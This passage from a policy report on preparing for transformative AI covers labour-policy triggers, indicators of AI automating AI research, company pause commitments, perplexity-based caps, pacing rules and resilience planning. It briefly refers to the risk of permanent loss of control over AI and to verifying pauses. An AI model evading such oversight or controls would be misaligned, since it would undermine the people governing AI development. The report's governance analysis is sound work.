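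Labour policies should respond to observed effects, such as lost jobs, falling wages and changes in productivity. Statisticians can measure these effects, and companies may take years to replace workers even after AI can do the work.

The researchers still want governments to set up the systems for both in advance, because doing so takes so long. The trigger formula for the sea barrier shows why. Suppose a country can cope with a rise of three percentage points in unemployment, and needs three years to pass laws on unemployment insurance and set up retraining. If AI adds half a point a year, the government can start when unemployment has risen by 1.5 points. If AI adds two points a year, the trigger is 3 − 2 × 3 = −3, so the government must start a year and a half before unemployment rises. If the laws and offices already exist and payments can begin within six months, the trigger at the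 faster rate is a rise of two points, which officials could observe before acting.

Even this system might fail if AI took over many kinds of office work at once, because retraining helps little when no comparable new jobs appear. A government that fears this outcome would do better to prepare income support than retraining courses.

For security, the researchers advise assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building a testing facility too early does much less harm than missing a dangerous capability. The earlier argument about unequal harms is strongest here, since testing is fairly cheap and has other uses.

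### Indicators and trip wires

The researchers propose five things to watch, each chosen because it bears on a dispute among forecasters or on security.

| Indicator | What to measure | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of reasoning | Scores on tests that a model cannot pass from memory | Whether today's methods are enough |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI largely does | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
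| Economic use | Productivity, and adoption beyond pilot projects | How fast capability changes the economy |
| Compute investment | Cost of training runs, and whether capability still rises with it | Whether larger models bring diminishing returns |
| Sensitive capabilities | Official tests of skill in cyberattack, biology and autonomous operation | When knowledge becomes the ability to act |

A table like this goes out of date quickly. In early 2026 the researchers placed the best models well below experts on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In October, OpenAI published new mathematical results from an internal model. The researchers expect annual reviews to be too slow if transformative AI comes soon, and suggest working more like financial traders, who follow many imperfect signals and constantly update their views.

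They warn against using these indicators to trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown benchmarks meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts dispute what it means to cross one, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

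The report's summary nevertheless calls for explicit and concrete triggers, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. The two positions are compatible, because crossing either threshold would lead officials to revise plans that assume transformative AI will arrive late, without committing them to a particular response.

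That is sensible for expensive or irreversible steps. But in the cited history, governments may have ignored the examination results partly because nobody had promised in advance to act on them. A trigger for reassessment therefore needs a deadline and a responsible official, or the reassessment may never happen.

### How close is AI to doing half of AI research?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) gives the company's own measurements of how much coding agents speed up its research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the estimated share of delegated tasks that agents completed without help.

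| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The 46 percent covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand to agents, so it is not directly comparable to RAND's trigger of 50 percent. If those tasks made up 40 percent of a team's work and the agents finished 46 percent of them, the agents would have done about 18 percent of the research.

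The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but 25 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If these were the only two kinds of task and the share of checks rose from 20 to 40 percent, the overall success rate would rise from 36 to 47 percent even if the agents had not improved.

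The success rate also does not measure research judgement. The OpenAI staff interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement and said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's models, came from people. They also said that Codex, its coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, so this limit may not last. From January to August, agents took on more work at every stage of research, but high-level planning remained rare, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

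Anthropic's measure comes closer to RAND's trigger. The company estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, weighted by the time people spend on each task, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and Claude produced some of the ratings. If the share kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would pass 50 percent around February 2027. This projection is crude, but a government that takes the trigger seriously should decide now who would carry out the reassessment.

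### A promise to pause

AI companies have set triggers for themselves. Mengesha finds that the leading companies' safety policies contain firm commitments to halt work on a model, or withhold it, if it lacks the required safeguards, and that they name a body to decide. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. It also said that evidence near a threshold was often too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed it.

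The first reason follows the logic of Tan's model, and it has the same weakness if one company's restraint makes others slow down too. It is also weaker if a short pause does a company little harm. OpenAI's leaders say that they paused training and evaluation of their top models in September and that this hurt them competitively, so a company can pause for a while and still compete. Anthropic could also have kept a promise to pause if its main rivals did. When a company drops a promise as it becomes harder to keep, everyone has a reason to discount its next one.

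A threshold in Anthropic's current policy shows that the ambiguity is a real difficulty. The company will judge that AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

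METR estimates a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the data fit either interpretation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and outsiders cannot check the rest of the case.

A trigger also has to specify which quantity it measures, because the same event could register as 2 on one indicator and 10 on another. Cotra calculates that doubling the pace of overall progress would require better algorithms to arrive two to three times as fast, since growth in compute supplies the rest. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so under a simple assumption their labour would have to be worth the square of that, or four to nine times as much. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten.

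### A shared cap, measured by perplexity

An industry-wide limit would answer Anthropic's first objection, because nobody would have to stop alone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (30 November), proposes evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if the safeguards are demanding, but the proposal does allow the limits to move.

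OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier that they be measured by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after pretraining, its first stage of training. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments, so lower is better. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki was already calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in September.

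Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. The loss is useful because it falls steadily, whereas an exam stops being informative once every model passes it.

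Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. Each company measures perplexity on its own code, so scores are not comparable between companies. A cap on pretraining would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. Kaplan thinks this path may be more dangerous. The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference comes from training after pretraining, so a cap on perplexity alone would not have limited this gain.

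The objection seems right, even though Kaplan works for a competitor and the index is Anthropic's own. A cap also needs at least one measure of the finished model. An outside body could make the perplexity scores comparable by testing every model on the same secret text. In reply, Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the labs. Neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks.

A regulator would need different observations to enforce other pacing rules. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists them for each rule.

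| Rule | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|
| A pause, with all compute serving customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | How the company classifies its compute, and its published safety research |
| A delay before AI research may use the newest models | Which model the researchers use |
| A ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

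The risk ceiling limits the danger directly, but it is the hardest to observe, and it may conflict with a promise not to fall too far behind a rival. In Gan's example, the most advanced model would carry 57 times the permitted risk without extra protection, so safety research must halve the risk about 5.8 times. That would take about 17 months if all compute went to safety research. Development normally takes 18 months and may take at most 12 more, for a total of 30. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 17 ÷ 30, or 57 percent, as productive as assumed, and nobody has measured that productivity.

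Gan proposes doing the safety research first. In the model, compute doubles every six months, so a company that spends a year on safety can then repeat its original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work or for customers. One such policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, while customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. These figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on data, but safety research would still come first for a company that doubted the exact percentages.

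### Resilience

Rules for developers are meant to prevent harm, but some will probably occur anyway. If safeguards stopped 99 percent of serious attempts at misuse and there were 100 independent attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeded in a given year would be about 63 percent.

According to Mengesha, such failures change where extra effort does the most good. Existing policies focus on prevention through testing, limits on use and audits, and do much less to prepare for its failure. Resilience is the ability to keep working through a shock and to learn from it. Institutions that lack it rely on prevention alone, which cannot remove all risk. A hospital that can treat patients when its computers fail is safer from both AI-assisted attacks and ordinary power cuts.

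Companies have little reason to pay for enough preparation, because the benefits are spread across society while the costs fall on whoever keeps spare capacity or slows a release. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must jointly pay to avoid a catastrophe. In these experiments, cooperation collapses if the players do not know where the threshold for catastrophe is, even when they would all prefer to cooperate.

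Mengesha proposes a public registry of crisis plans. An independent panel would describe possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating the threshold at which they would act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Those with good plans might gain access to public compute, and those who failed to act on their plans could lose a deposit. The registry would expose gaps, such as two agencies that each expect the other to take charge. It also avoids RAND's objection to trip wires, since an organisation could revise its plan as circumstances changed.

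Resilience helps only with harms that a society survives. It can help with cyberattacks, fraud and job losses, but no society recovers from a permanent loss of control over AI, and Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most for such risks. Resilience also depends on effects arriving slowly enough for people to adapt, and under the shortest forecasts they would have little time to do so.

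### If transformative AI arrives within two years

Sarma and colleagues concede that, on the shortest credible timelines, many of their preparations may not be ready in time and most of their research proposals would not matter. The AI Futures Project's November forecast is one such timeline. Whether a measure is still worthwhile on a timeline that short depends on how much of it a government could have working within months. The lead times below are rough guesses.

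| Measure | Full version | Version possible within months |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise | Recruit and train permanent staff (3–5 years) | Borrow specialists from universities and companies |
| Testing AI systems | Build new methods and laboratories (2–4 years) | Give existing institutes more staff and earlier access |
| Tracking trends | Agree common reporting standards (1–2 years) | Collect the figures that companies already keep |
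| International forums | Create a body that can verify limits (5 years or more) | Name emergency contacts through existing bodies |
| Labour support | Pass new insurance and retraining laws (2–5 years) | Pay cash through the existing tax system |
| Resilience | Replace weak systems in hospitals and utilities (5 years or more) | Write response plans and run drills |

Tracking and response planning are the most feasible measures if transformative AI arrives soon, because the companies already hold the data and a plan takes only weeks to write. Testing is partly feasible, since Britain's AI Security Institute already examines some models before release. Governments can gain technical expertise quickly by borrowing specialists, but this is less useful than it looks because those specialists often come from the companies the government wants to test, and the other measures need the same few people.

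The slow versions can still be worth starting. By the same rule as for Ord's book, if the chance that AI arrives first is 20 to 50 percent, a two-year programme begun now must do 1.25 to 2 times as much good as a quick substitute to be worth choosing. At Kokotajlo's earlier odds, a six-year programme must do 2.7 times as much good. Permanent experts might well meet that threshold, but a retraining scheme might not if the jobs it trains people for also disappear.

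Two states that want to stop racing to build transformative AI each need a way to check that the other has stopped. Emergency contacts let governments warn each other but don't provide that check, and states are unlikely to develop one in the few months when they need it. A small team working on verification costs little and would be useful to any government that might later want a pause.
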